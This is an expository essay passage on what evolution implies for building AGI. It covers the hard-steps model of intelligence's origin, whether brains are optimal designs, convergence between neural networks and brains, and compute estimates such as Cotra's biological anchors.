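Octopuses, crows and elephants are better evidence about brains, because much of their intelligence evolved separately from ours. They also avoid most of the selection effect, since we would be here to study octopuses even if they had not evolved intelligence. What we can learn from each animal depends on when its ancestors split from ours and on what the shared ancestor already had. The dates below are conventional round figures.

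| Animal | Last common ancestor with humans | What that ancestor probably had |
|---|---|---|
| Octopus | More than 550 million years ago | Neurons, and at most a very simple brain |
| Crow | About 320 million years ago | A vertebrate brain that could learn by trial and error |
| Elephant | About 100 million years ago | A mammalian brain with a neocortex |

The octopus provides evidence about the longest stretch of evolution. Mills and colleagues describe its common ancestor with mammals as presumably some tiny marine worm, "and quite unintelligent", yet octopuses use tools. Crows also use tools, though they have no neocortex. Elephants have large brains and complicated social lives, but they inherited the neocortex from the same ancestor as we did, so they are evidence only about evolution after that ancestor. Mills and colleagues also quote a comparative study by Roth and Dicke, who found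 no higher cognitive ability in humans without a precursor in other animals.

This is fairly good evidence that evolving from a worm to a crow or an octopus did not require extraordinary luck, but it is no evidence about earlier steps. All these animals inherited neurons, and the electrical excitability that neurons depend on goes back to microbes. If the unlikely step was the origin of life, complex cells, or neurons, then every intelligent animal on Earth depends on that same event, so the number of intelligent animals can't show how unlikely it was.

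A brain design that works well for an octopus or a crow may not extend to human-level intelligence, however much selection favours intelligence. Their ways of life may have limited them, since most octopuses live for only a year or two and a crow has to carry its brain through the air. Or their brains could be local optima, designs that no small change improves. Nobody can tell which explanation is right from the living animals.

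No other species has reached human-level intelligence. Mills and colleagues suggest that humans may have prevented others from doing so by taking over the niche and driving rivals such as the Neanderthals to extinction, although researchers dispute whether that is how the Neanderthals disappeared. Neanderthals would hardly count as an independent success anyway, because they were close relatives who shared almost all of our evolutionary history. Humans also could not have blocked competitors before humans existed, and Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years. Mills and colleagues point out that geologists might not recognise the remains of a very old industrial civilisation, but that is not evidence that one existed.

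### Why the chance grows as t^n

The timing of evolution offers a different kind of evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's expected life of ten billion years. He saw no reason for the pace of evolution to be related to the lifetime of a star. If intelligence typically evolved in much less time than a star's lifetime, humans would probably have appeared much earlier. If it typically took about as long, that would be an odd coincidence. Carter preferred a third explanation, that intelligence typically takes far longer. Nearly all planets would then run out of time before it evolved, and on the few where it did evolve, it would tend to appear after a good part of the available time had passed.

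He supposed that the delay came from a small number of hard steps, the idea behind Hanson's later model. The mathematics is short. Suppose the first step has a constant small chance λ₁ of happening in any unit of time. The chance that it happens within a time t is then about λ₁t. The second step, with chance λ₂ per unit of time, can't happen until the first is done. If the first happens at time s, the second has only t − s left, and its chance is about λ₂(t − s). Adding up over every possible s between 0 and t gives:

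P(both steps by time t) ≈ λ₁λ₂t²/2

Each further step adds another factor of t, so for n steps:

P(all n steps by time t) ≈ λ₁λ₂…λₙ × tⁿ/n!

Because the λs and n! don't change with time, the chance grows as t^n. To use invented numbers, if each step takes 50 billion years on average and the planet stays habitable for 5 billion, the chance of completing one step in that time is about 10 per cent. For two steps it is about 0.5 per cent, and for three it is about one in 6,000.

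Hanson illustrated a stranger consequence with a lock-picker who has one hour to open five locks in order, by trial and error. The locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, so he will almost always fail. When he does succeed, the two easy locks take about their usual time, but the ten-hour and hundred-hour locks each take a little under a quarter of an hour, because he can only finish if he is quick with both. About the same amount of time is left at the end.

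On a successful planet, the hard steps should therefore be spread fairly evenly through the habitable lifetime, however much they differ in difficulty. With n steps there are n + 1 gaps of equal average length, counting the time left over after the last step. Watson writes the expected date of the m-th step as m × t_h/(n + 1), where t_h is the habitable lifetime.

### Counting steps from the time remaining

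The time left over can therefore be used to estimate n.

Carter's figures leave about half of the Sun's life remaining, which suggests one hard step, or two at most. Later climate models gave life a much shorter future. According to Mills and colleagues, they predict that heat or a lack of carbon dioxide will kill off the biosphere, or at least its land plants, between 1 and 1.9 billion years from now. If the Earth is habitable for 5.7 billion years in all and 1.1 billion remain, about a fifth of the total is left, which implies five equal gaps and therefore four hard steps. Watson gives a range of three to six steps.

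The estimate of the number of hard steps is loose because it rests on one planet. If intelligence requires n hard steps, a planet where it evolves has a 0.8^n chance of getting there with at least a fifth of its habitable time left. That chance is 41 per cent for four steps, 11 per cent for ten and about 1 per cent for twenty. Earth's remaining time is therefore strong evidence against twenty hard steps but only weak evidence against ten.

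We also can't infer from the dates how lucky we were. If someone picks two locks within an hour, the time spent on each will be about the same on average, even if one lock usually takes ten hours and the other a hundred. Similarly, the timing of evolution would look much the same whether intelligence evolves on one planet in a thousand or one in 10^1000. The model can suggest how many improbable steps there were, but not how improbable each one was.

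### Mills and Watson on the late arrival of humans

Mills and colleagues compared eight published lists of candidate hard steps. All eight include the origins of life and of *Homo sapiens*. Six include the eukaryotic cell, the complex cell type of animals and plants. Five include oxygen-producing photosynthesis, and four include the multicellular body of animals. Only one includes animal intelligence. The five most common candidates are fairly evenly spaced, on average 0.84 billion years apart, and Mills and colleagues accept that this fits the hard-steps model.

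They doubt that the steps were improbable. The main reason to think the steps were improbable is that each seems to have happened only once, but that could have other explanations. The first lineage to make a step may have taken all the available space and shut out later ones. Or several lineages may have made the step, and all but one died out without leaving a trace.

Their best example is the chloroplast, the structure in which plants carry out photosynthesis. Chloroplasts descend from bacteria that an ancient cell took in more than a billion years ago, and biologists long treated the event as unique. But an amoeba called *Paulinella chromatophora* acquired its own photosynthetic structures from a different bacterium only 90 to 140 million years ago. Three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If the *Paulinella* group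 had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly know nothing about it.

Mills and colleagues attribute the dates to conditions on Earth. The early atmosphere had almost no oxygen, and the level rose in stages. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level, which the atmosphere reached reliably only about 400 million years ago. Humans therefore could not have lived here for the first 91 per cent of the Earth's history, however favourable the mutations. Animals and eukaryotic cells needed much less oxygen, but they too could not have appeared until there was some. On this account, humans evolved late because the atmosphere could not have supported them earlier, and Carter was wrong to think that nothing could have delayed us.

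They don't claim to have falsified the hard-steps model, only to have found a testable alternative. They acknowledge that its weak point is the assumption that planets like ours usually accumulate oxygen. If most never do, intelligence still depends on an improbable step, but one in geology rather than biology.

Watson defends the model, which he calls a "toy", by building the delays into it. He allows about half a billion years between the first oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the rise of oxygen in the atmosphere, and a billion or more between the first eukaryotes and the changes that made large animals possible. During these periods the next hard step could not happen. With a total delay of Δ, the expected date of the last step becomes:

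(n × t_h + Δ)/(n + 1)

A delay of 1.5 billion years leaves 4.2 billion of the 5.7 billion years for hard steps to occur. The 1.1 billion years still to come are then slightly more than a quarter of the usable time, so the best estimate falls from four hard steps to between two and three. Watson's preferred candidates are oxygen-producing photosynthesis, the eukaryotic cell, and the emergence of humans.

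A path with fewer hard steps doesn't necessarily depend less on luck. As the earlier correction for luck showed, a given small chance of success takes far more extra time to overcome when there are fewer hard steps.

Watson's version explains the late arrival of humans, the even spacing and the absence of visible aliens with very few assumptions. But the spacing is less certain than it appears. Donoghue, Lenton and colleagues (2025), in *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres*, report that estimates for the origin of modern eukaryotes differ by well over a billion years. Both models also fit the one history we have, and Watson agrees that people can reasonably defend the alternative. Telescope observations may eventually help decide between them. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough, while Watson expects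 astronomers will almost certainly find none. Some reactions produce oxygen without life, so Watson would want to see a gas such as methane alongside it.

### Rare conditions or a rare design

For AI, the most important candidate is the last one, the emergence of humans, and neither model does much to show whether it was likely or lucky. Oxygen can't explain why humans took another 400 million years to appear after the air became breathable. But a step that typically takes 400 million years would be easy by Carter's standard, since it could happen at any point over billions of years.

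There was probably at most one hard step after the human line separated from that of chimpanzees, because the split happened only six to nine million years ago and hard steps should on average be hundreds of millions of years apart. Watson uses the same argument against counting several early transitions in the history of cells as separate hard steps.

If human-level intelligence depended on a rare event, that event could have been unlikely in itself, or quite likely but only once some earlier event had happened. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* notes that people use "contingency" for both. Citrate use in Lenski's *E. coli* experiment was closer to the second kind. It was rare because the right genetic background and conditions were rare, and when other researchers supplied the conditions, it evolved within weeks.

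Human-level intelligence may be rare because big brains use a lot of energy, and few animals have lived in circumstances where a much bigger one would have left them with more surviving offspring. Many lineages might then have been within reach of a workable design that selection never favoured. The rarity of intelligence in nature wouldn't be evidence that it is hard to engineer, since machines don't need breathable air or a long childhood, and engineers can reward them for solving problems even when this wouldn't have helped an animal reproduce. Alternatively, many animals may have been under pressure to become more intelligent but couldn't, because the design is hard to find. Engineers would then face the same difficulty, and better conditions alone wouldn't remove it.

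## Whether evolved brains are good designs

An engineer who copies the brain assumes that it is a good design. A brain can suit an animal and still be a poor guide for building a machine, so we first have to ask what the brain's design is good for.

### Three meanings of "optimal"

Someone who calls a brain optimal could mean that:

- it is best for reproduction, so no other brain would leave the animal with more descendants in the environment where it evolved;
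- it is best under biological constraints, so no other brain that grows from living cells on the same diet would do the animal's tasks better;
- it is best for general problem solving, so no physical system of any kind would solve a wide range of problems better.

A brain can be well suited to reproduction without being good at solving problems in general. *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008), an essay on enhancing human abilities, mentions bats that hunt in the open air. These bats have relatively small brains. Catching insects takes less brainwork when there are no branches in the way, and flying already takes a lot of energy, so a bigger brain would be extra weight to feed and carry. The bat's brain may therefore be close to the best for reproduction, and perhaps close to the best that living cells can do at that weight. It is nowhere near the best for solving problems in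 general, and further selection for catching insects in the open wouldn't change that.

Biologists who admire an animal's design usually mean that it helps the animal reproduce or performs well within biological limits. Evidence that a brain does well by those standards is common, but an engineer can't learn much from it about general problem solving.

### Where brains come close to the ideal

To measure how good a design is, you need to know what the best possible one would look like. Researchers can calculate this for a few simple jobs in the nervous system.

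One such job is reporting brightness. A neuron can only distinguish a limited number of response levels, and it wastes them if it reserves many for contrasts that hardly ever occur. The ideal is to use every level equally often, which means that the response to a contrast c should be

response(c) = maximum response × (share of contrasts in the environment that are below c)

In 1981 the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin measured the contrasts in natural scenes such as woodland and used them to calculate this curve. It closely matched recordings from cells just behind the light receptors in a blowfly's eye.

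Nerve fibres take up space and use energy, so a good layout puts heavily connected parts close together. Christopher Cherniak checked this in the 1990s for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. He treated its nervous system as 11 clusters, which can be lined up in 11! ways, or about 40 million. The worm's actual order needed the least wire. But in 2006, Marcus Kaiser and Claus Hilgetag moved individual neurons instead of whole clusters and found layouts that needed substantially less. The real worm has some long connections that use extra wire but let signals cross the body in fewer steps. Its layout is therefore a compromise between saving wire and sending signals quickly, and whether it counts as optimal depends on how much each matters to the worm.

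The human brain also uses very little power. By Bostrom and Sandberg's figures, it makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass and uses about 20 per cent of its energy. A resting adult uses roughly 100 watts, so the brain uses about 20. A single chip used to train AI models can draw several hundred. Low power use matters much less to a company that can buy electricity than it did to an animal that often went hungry, just as a bird's fuel economy mattered little to the builders of aircraft.

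These impressive results come from the fly and the worm, cases where someone could write down the ideal answer. Nobody can do this for planning, language or scientific reasoning, so we have no comparable measurement for the abilities that matter most to AGI. Good engineering in a fly's eye is only weak evidence of equally good engineering in the parts of the brain we use for algebra.

### Limits that come with being an animal

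Some of the brain's features reflect what it is made of. Neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, and their signals travel at about 100 metres per second at most. Transistors switch billions of times a second. Bostrom and Sandberg explain that evolution never had such fast components available because DNA codes for proteins, which work in water using fairly weak chemical forces. They doubt that any animal could have evolved a silicon chip, however useful, for the same sort of reason that no animal has a titanium skeleton.

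Food and birth also limit brain size. The brain, heart, gut, kidneys and liver together use 70 per cent of the energy of a body at rest, so a bigger brain means more time finding food or less energy for another organ. In newborns the brain alone uses about 60 per cent. The baby's head also has to fit through the birth canal, which can't widen much in a species that walks upright. More brain growth after birth would avoid this problem but lengthen childhood, and Bostrom and Sandberg point out that slow maturation was much riskier for our ancestors than it is today.

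Animals also inherit layouts that can't easily change. In the eyes of all vertebrates, including ours, the nerve fibres lie in front of the light receptors and leave through a hole in the retina, which creates a blind spot. The octopus eye evolved separately and has no such hole. Some biologists argue that the vertebrate arrangement supplies the receptors with blood more effectively. They may well be right, but it is hard to see the hole itself as a benefit.

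A layout like this can persist if it is a local optimum. Bostrom and Sandberg give the example of the appendix. Our ancestors, who had no surgeons to treat appendicitis, might have been better off without one. But a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so selection may have kept the organ from disappearing. This explanation is plausible, but similar explanations for the brain are harder to test because no one knows what the better design would be.

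Finally, evolution takes time. Suppose that a mutation raises fitness by a fraction s. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by a factor of roughly 1 + s each generation. To get from 0.01 per cent of the population to 50 per cent, this ratio has to grow about 10,000-fold, which takes

ln(10,000)/s ≈ 9.2/s generations

An advantage of 0.1 per cent therefore needs about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, and an advantage of 10 per cent needs 92 generations. Bostrom and Sandberg give the same figures. They describe the mutation as recessive, but the arithmetic fits one that helps even in a single copy. A truly recessive mutation would take far longer, because at first almost nobody would have two copies.

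People invented writing about 5,500 years ago, or some 220 generations back. By the formula, a mutation that improved reading would have needed an advantage of more than 4 per cent to become common by now, but for most of that time hardly anyone could read. According to Bostrom and Sandberg, hunter-gatherers seem to have needed to count only to five or ten. People read, do mathematics and write programs with brains that evolved for other things. These are among the abilities people most want from AGI, and there is little reason to think the human brain is anywhere near the best possible design for them.

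### Bostrom and Sandberg's test

Bostrom and Sandberg wanted to know when a drug or a genetic change could safely improve a healthy person. Their test asks why, if the change would be such an improvement, people haven't already evolved that way. They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, updated it and kept the same three kinds of answer:

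- **Changed trade-offs.** The body suited conditions that no longer hold. Fitting a car with winter tyres takes much less skill than designing the car.
- **Different values.** Selection favoured reproduction, and we care about other things. Contraception is an obvious improvement by many people's standards and an obvious failure by the standard of leaving descendants.
- **Options out of evolution's reach.** The improvement needs materials that living things can't make, or several changes at once that are harmful one at a time, or more generations than there have been.

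If one of these answers fits, a general belief that nature knows best is no longer a reason to expect the change to fail, although it may still fail for ordinary reasons. If nobody can think of a reason the trait didn't evolve, the change probably has a hidden drawback and, under the test, it calls for great caution.

Powell and Buchanan criticised the test for assuming that evolution produces optimal designs. Bostrom and colleagues replied that the test is meant to find the ways in which evolved designs aren't optimal. Someone who thinks too highly of evolution will reject some changes that would have worked, so a change that person accepts deserves more confidence. This argument addresses only the mistake of rejecting good changes. Accepting bad ones seems at least as likely, because it is easy to invent a plausible story about why something didn't evolve, and a wrong story can make a bad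 change pass.

The test needs some adapting before it applies to AI. Much of the danger in altering a person comes from interfering with an intricate body that nobody fully understands. An engineer who starts from scratch avoids that problem but also lacks the benefit of a body that already works. Bostrom and Sandberg compare some enhancements to turning a BMW into a crude rain collector, which a mediocre technician could do without being able to build a car. So the test can show that the brain's design leaves room for improvement, but not that we can build something as good. It can still help AI engineers decide which features of the brain are worth copying.

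#### Brain size

Brain size and measured cognitive ability are correlated in people, at about 0.33 in the 2008 essay and about 0.4 in the update. Squaring these figures shows that brain size is associated with about 11 to 16 per cent of the variation in ability. If bigger brains help even a little, why didn't human brains evolve to be bigger?

A larger brain probably wasn't beyond evolution's reach. The brain grew quickly in the human lineage, which Bostrom and colleagues take as a sign that fairly simple genetic mechanisms control its size. The better explanation for why it didn't grow larger is that bigger brains need more food, make birth more dangerous and lengthen childhood, and these drawbacks outweighed the benefits. Many people now have plenty of food and access to caesarean sections, so the trade-off has changed, and a moderate increase in brain growth passes the test.

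The case is clearer still for machines, because childbirth doesn't limit their size. An engineer has no reason to treat the size of the human brain as a natural stopping point. But intelligence depends on more than size. Elephants have much larger brains than we do, and a correlation of 0.4 between brain size and intelligence leaves most of the differences between people unexplained.

#### Memory

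Bostrom and colleagues give a less straightforward example, a hypothetical pill that improves long-term memory. If our ancestors could easily have evolved better memory, and the relevant trade-offs haven't changed, the remaining explanation for why they didn't is that better memory reduced reproduction in some way. We would need to know how before deciding whether the drawback is acceptable. Researchers engineered a strain of "Doogie" mice to have better memories, but the mice also turned out to be more sensitive to pain. This would probably have been a disadvantage in the wild, and a person might not want it either.

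A computer's memory has no such connection to pain, and a machine can store exact copies of huge amounts of text, so this reason for a limited memory doesn't apply to it. But there may be others. If forgetting details helps people notice what different experiences have in common, a machine that kept everything would need another way to do that. Bostrom and colleagues are similarly wary of drugs that reduce sleep, because sleep has functions that we understand poorly. It would be rash for an engineer to ignore sleep or forgetting as confidently as they can ignore a feature that exists because of the birth canal.

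### Artificial networks as a second sample

Another way to judge a design is to see whether an independent process arrives at the same one. Separate lines of animals provide some evidence, but they all use neurons. Artificial neural networks are made differently, and researchers can look inside them.

When a network processes a picture, each of its layers turns the picture into a long list of numbers, called a representation. We can't compare two networks' lists directly, since they differ in length and the order of the numbers is arbitrary. We can, however, compare which pictures each network treats as similar. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, do this by writing f(x) for the list that a network produces from picture x and defining the similarity of two pictures as the inner product

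K(x₁, x₂) = ⟨f(x₁), f(x₂)⟩

For each picture, they list the k most similar pictures according to each of two networks. The score is the average share of the k pictures that appear on both lists. It is 1 if the lists always match. For unrelated networks it averages k/(n − 1), where n is the total number of pictures, so if k is 10 and n is 1,001, the average is 0.01.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models that differed in structure, training method and data. The models that did well on a broad set of visual tasks were more alike than those that did badly. The paper then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its grouping of the captions resembled the vision models' grouping of the pictures.

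Huh and colleagues propose that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they call "platonic" after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. They give three reasons: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training tends to favour simple solutions, especially in larger networks. They think brains fit the pattern because brains must also extract structure from images and sounds.

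If this is right, it supports the view that the brain is well designed. An animal's visual system has to serve many purposes, so it should end up near the same solution as a capable artificial neural network, and that solution would be good for reasons unrelated to limits on energy or skull size.

But the best agreement between language and vision was only 0.16. That is well above chance, but about five out of six neighbours were still different. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or a real difference. Missing information may explain some of the gap, since a caption leaves out most of what is in a picture, and more detailed captions gave higher scores.

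### How much of the agreement is real

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) soon challenged the measurements, showing in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some similarity scores rise simply because networks get bigger.

One cause is width, the number of values in a layer. Take two unrelated layers with d₁ and d₂ values and compare them on n pictures. The total squared covariance between them isn't zero on average, as one might expect. With standardised, independent values it is

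d₁d₂/(n − 1)

After normalisation, this gives a chance score that grows roughly in proportion to d/n, so wider networks look more alike. Deeper networks also look more alike, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, and more layers mean more chances of a lucky match.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the pairings, so that pictures went with the wrong captions, and each time chose the best layers again and recalculated the scores. They counted only agreement above this baseline. The trend towards convergence largely disappeared for measures that compare the whole structure of two representations. Significant agreement remained on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were.

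*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) raises the separate problem that a picture can have many valid captions and a caption can fit many pictures. When the test allows for this, agreement about neighbours falls too.

Neither criticism is settled. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the loss of the overall trend can result from the way the correction handles the best match over layers, so they regard convergence of the whole structure as an open question. They also attribute the fall in neighbour agreement on larger test sets at least partly to the test becoming harder, because the ten nearest pictures are closer together when there are more to choose from. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures that kept their trend and those that lost it differ in what they compare as well as in scale.

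So networks seem increasingly to treat the same things as alike, but that is a much weaker finding than the claim that they are approaching one complete model of reality.

### Better vision models, worse models of the brain

Networks might resemble each other without resembling brains. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that if networks are approaching an ideal representation that brains share, then larger and more capable networks should resemble brains more.

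For several years, vision models became more like the brain's visual system as they got better at recognising objects. Researchers usually compare the models with inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system in monkeys and people that responds to objects. They show the same pictures to a monkey and a network, fit a formula that predicts the activity of the monkey's neurons from the network's activity, and test it on new pictures. In the early 2010s, Yamins and colleagues found that networks trained only to recognise objects predicted the neurons' activity well, and later networks that recognised objects more accurately also predicted it better.

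Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, found that the trend had reversed. They used recordings from 95 neurons in two monkeys. Each monkey fixed its gaze on many different points in each of 14 pictures, which revealed which parts of a picture the neurons responded to. Among 135 networks, those that scored highest on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, tended to predict the neurons' responses less well. One network with 74.3 per cent accuracy on ImageNet predicted them as well as another with 84.9 per cent. The neurons responded strongly to faces and objects, while the parts of a highly accurate network that best matched the neurons responded strongly to backgrounds.

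This is a small and unusual sample, because the neurons came from areas that respond especially to faces. But *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports the same pattern in other data. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of how well models predict brain recordings, the best networks' predictions improved as ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70 per cent, where they explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Above that accuracy, the predictions got worse. In a collection of several hundred networks, 111 matched human accuracy and four exceeded it. One of those four, released in 2023, matched the monkeys' neural responses no more closely than a network from 2019.

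They also compared networks with people. In an online game, players highlighted the parts of a picture that show what the object is. The network that best matched these choices captured about half of the variation in them. More accurate networks matched them much less closely, because they relied increasingly on features such as background textures and even labels in the picture.

However, networks can be accurate without this drawback. In the 2023 study, Linsley and colleagues trained six networks with an extra penalty for relying on parts of the picture other than those people had highlighted. These networks predicted the activity of the monkeys' neurons better than any of the others, without losing accuracy. The problem therefore seems to come more from the training than from the networks' structure.

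A newer model isn't always a worse match for the brain. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) compared models with scans of the human visual cortex, and the closest match was V-JEPA 2, a recent family of models that learns from video without labels. But very different models got similar scores. On one of the two measures, the best of them predicted a person's brain responses at least as well as another person's brain did, so that measure can no longer separate good models from very good ones. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) used scans of eight people who had looked at the same photographs to test which parts of the brain's response each model could recover. Models with good overall predictions could still miss parts of the response that other people's brains predicted.

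These results are compatible if networks are becoming more like one another but not more like the brain. In that case, the common factor may be their training material.

### What networks learn from people

People have selected or shaped almost everything a network learns from. They decide what to photograph, put the interesting object in the middle and write the caption. Engineers also often try to imitate human performance. Huh and colleagues list this as a possible reason for convergence on human-like representations "even if other kinds of intelligence are in fact possible."

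Language models trained only on text, for example, arrange colours in much the same way as people perceive them. This is weak evidence of independent discovery, because people with human eyes wrote the text. Huh and colleagues got a roughly similar arrangement from photographs alone, by counting which colours appear near each other. That is better evidence, but cameras record red, green and blue because those suit human vision. A camera designed for bees, which see ultraviolet, would record different wavelengths.

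The best remedy is to vary the data and keep everything else the same. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025), researchers trained eight versions of one vision model from scratch, varying its size, the amount of training and the type of image. If networks trained on ordinary photographs match the human brain better than those trained on other images, the match depends partly on training with the kind of images people see, and can't come purely from finding the one best way to represent the world. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) goes further and argues that some of the apparent agreement between networks may come from spurious correlations instead of a shared reality.

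Measuring a network's agreement with monkey brains instead only partly avoids the problem. Monkeys didn't learn to see from the internet, but they and people inherited much the same visual system from a common ancestor. A network that picks up human habits of seeing from photographs will therefore also resemble a monkey's visual system more closely.

Human-made data also weakens the opposite conclusion, that engineers have found a better design than the brain's. A watermark can help a network guess what is in a stock photograph but not recognise the same object on a table, and an animal that relied on such cues would not survive long. Some of the superhuman accuracy on ImageNet may therefore reflect skill at a test made of internet pictures rather than better vision.

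Artificial networks and animal brains agree most convincingly in the first steps of vision, where both develop detectors for edges at particular angles. Similar detectors emerge when researchers compute an efficient way to encode natural images, without using labels or captions. Huh and colleagues also cite experiments in which researchers joined the front of one network to the back of another and found that early layers were easier to swap than later ones. The brain's first steps in processing an image are therefore probably close to what any good visual system would do, and an engineer could copy them with some confidence. There is no comparable evidence for the later stages, where brains and networks turn edges into objects and objects into decisions.

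## How much computation evolution used

Estimates of how much computation evolution used are usually given in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Total computation is measured in FLOP, and computing speed in FLOP per second. The two best-known estimates for evolution are easy to confuse because one is a speed and the other is a total.

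### Shulman and Bostrom's estimate

Shulman and Bostrom ask how fast a computer would have to be to rerun the evolution of nervous systems in one year. They count neurons instead of animals because scoring the candidates is usually the part of an evolutionary algorithm that takes the most computation. To score a brain, the program has to let it develop, learn and act, which means simulating its neurons.

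There are about 10^19 insects in the world. Shulman and Bostrom assume that each has 10^5 neurons, as a fruit fly does, which gives 10^24 neurons in total, although most small insects may have only a few thousand each. They multiply this total by ten to include all other animals, from tiny crustaceans to mammals, and get 10^25. Humans hardly affect the result, because before farming there were fewer than 10^7 of them with fewer than 10^11 neurons each, or fewer than 10^18 neurons altogether.

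A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP for each second of simulated time. Fitting a billion years into one year means running everything a billion times faster than life, so the computer needs

10^25 neurons × 10^3 FLOP per second × 10^9 = 10^37 FLOP per second

The answer depends heavily on how much detail a simulated neuron needs:

| Model of the neuron | FLOP per second for each neuron | Speed of computer needed (FLOP per second) |
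|---|---|---|
| Higher-level model that treats groups of neurons together | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 |
| Electrically realistic neuron (the Hodgkin-Huxley model) | 1,200,000 | 10^40 |
| Realistic neuron divided into many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44. The high end matches their inputs, but the low end should be about 10^34. To get 10^31, simulating a neuron would have to take only a thousandth of a FLOP per second, or one operation every 17 minutes, and the least demanding models they describe need at least a thousand times as much.

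This affects Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that a century of progress in computing would not be enough. The fastest computer at the time, Japan's K computer, performed 10^16 FLOP per second, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times faster. At that rate, a century would multiply the K computer's speed by 10^15, to 10^31 FLOP per second. That would be just about enough for the printed low end, but it is a thousand times too slow for the corrected low end, so their conclusion holds with the corrected figure.

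A computer that runs at 10^37 FLOP per second for a year (about 3 × 10^7 seconds) performs about 3 × 10^44 FLOP in total, which is the figure to compare with other estimates.

### Cotra's evolution anchor

Ajeya Cotra wrote her Bio Anchors report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), as a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to know when to expect very powerful AI. She defined TAI, or transformative AI, as software with at least as much impact on the world as the Industrial Revolution. She took the human brain as proof that a general intelligence can be trained, and asked how much computation went into "training" the brain.

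One of her answers was all the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, list her inputs. The period is about 10^16 seconds. The typical creature is a nematode, a tiny roundworm, whose nervous system performs perhaps 10^4 FLOP per second. About 10^21 such creatures are alive at any moment. So

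10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second = 10^41 FLOP

Cotra's total is about 3,000 times smaller than Shulman and Bostrom's because of three differences, none of them surprising. A nematode has around 300 neurons, so 10^21 nematodes have 3 × 10^23 neurons, about a thirtieth of Shulman and Bostrom's count. At 10^4 FLOP per second for 300 neurons, each neuron also uses about a thirtieth as much computation as in their simple model. The remaining factor of three comes from the different lengths of time the estimates assume.

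The blogger Scott Alexander's retrospective on the forecast, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP. This is almost certainly a slip, because Cotra's own inputs multiply to 10^41 and other summaries of her work also report 10^41. The 10^45 figure happens to match an estimate that Ege Erdil made by a different method, described below.

### The lifetime anchor and the others

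Cotra's lowest anchor counts the computation one brain does while it grows up. *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* starts from 10^15 FLOP per second for about 30 years (10^9 seconds), which comes to 10^24 FLOP. The 10^15 figure is uncertain. It comes from Joe Carlsmith's report for the same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, in which one estimation method gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. The lifetime total could therefore be between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP.

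In 2019, 10^24 FLOP cost about $10 million. AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft II, had already used a tenth of that computation. Cotra thought it implausible that technology on the scale of the Industrial Revolution could cost so little without anyone having built it. Human-made machines are also often less efficient than natural ones. After she adjusted for such reasons, her median for this anchor was 10^28 FLOP, according to a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

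Four more anchors fall between the lifetime and evolution anchors. Three assume that a transformative model would do about as much computation per second as a brain, and use neural network scaling to estimate how much training it would need. They differ in the "horizon", roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. The genome anchor instead gives the model as many adjustable numbers as there are bytes in human DNA.

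| Anchor | Median training requirement (FLOP) | Weight in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of days to decades | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10 per cent probability to every anchor being much too low. The figures are all based on the algorithms of 2020. She then projected how quickly algorithms would improve, computing prices would fall and companies' spending would grow, and arrived at a median date of about 2050.

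### Real training runs

Training GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 10^23 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt cite Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, released in 2023. Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. Developers rarely publish these numbers, so outsiders estimate them from information such as the number of chips and the length of the training run.

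Training GPT-4 therefore took about 20 times as much computation as Cotra's unadjusted figure for a human lifetime, and training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much. Grok 4's total is still only about a twentieth of the adjusted figure of 10^28.

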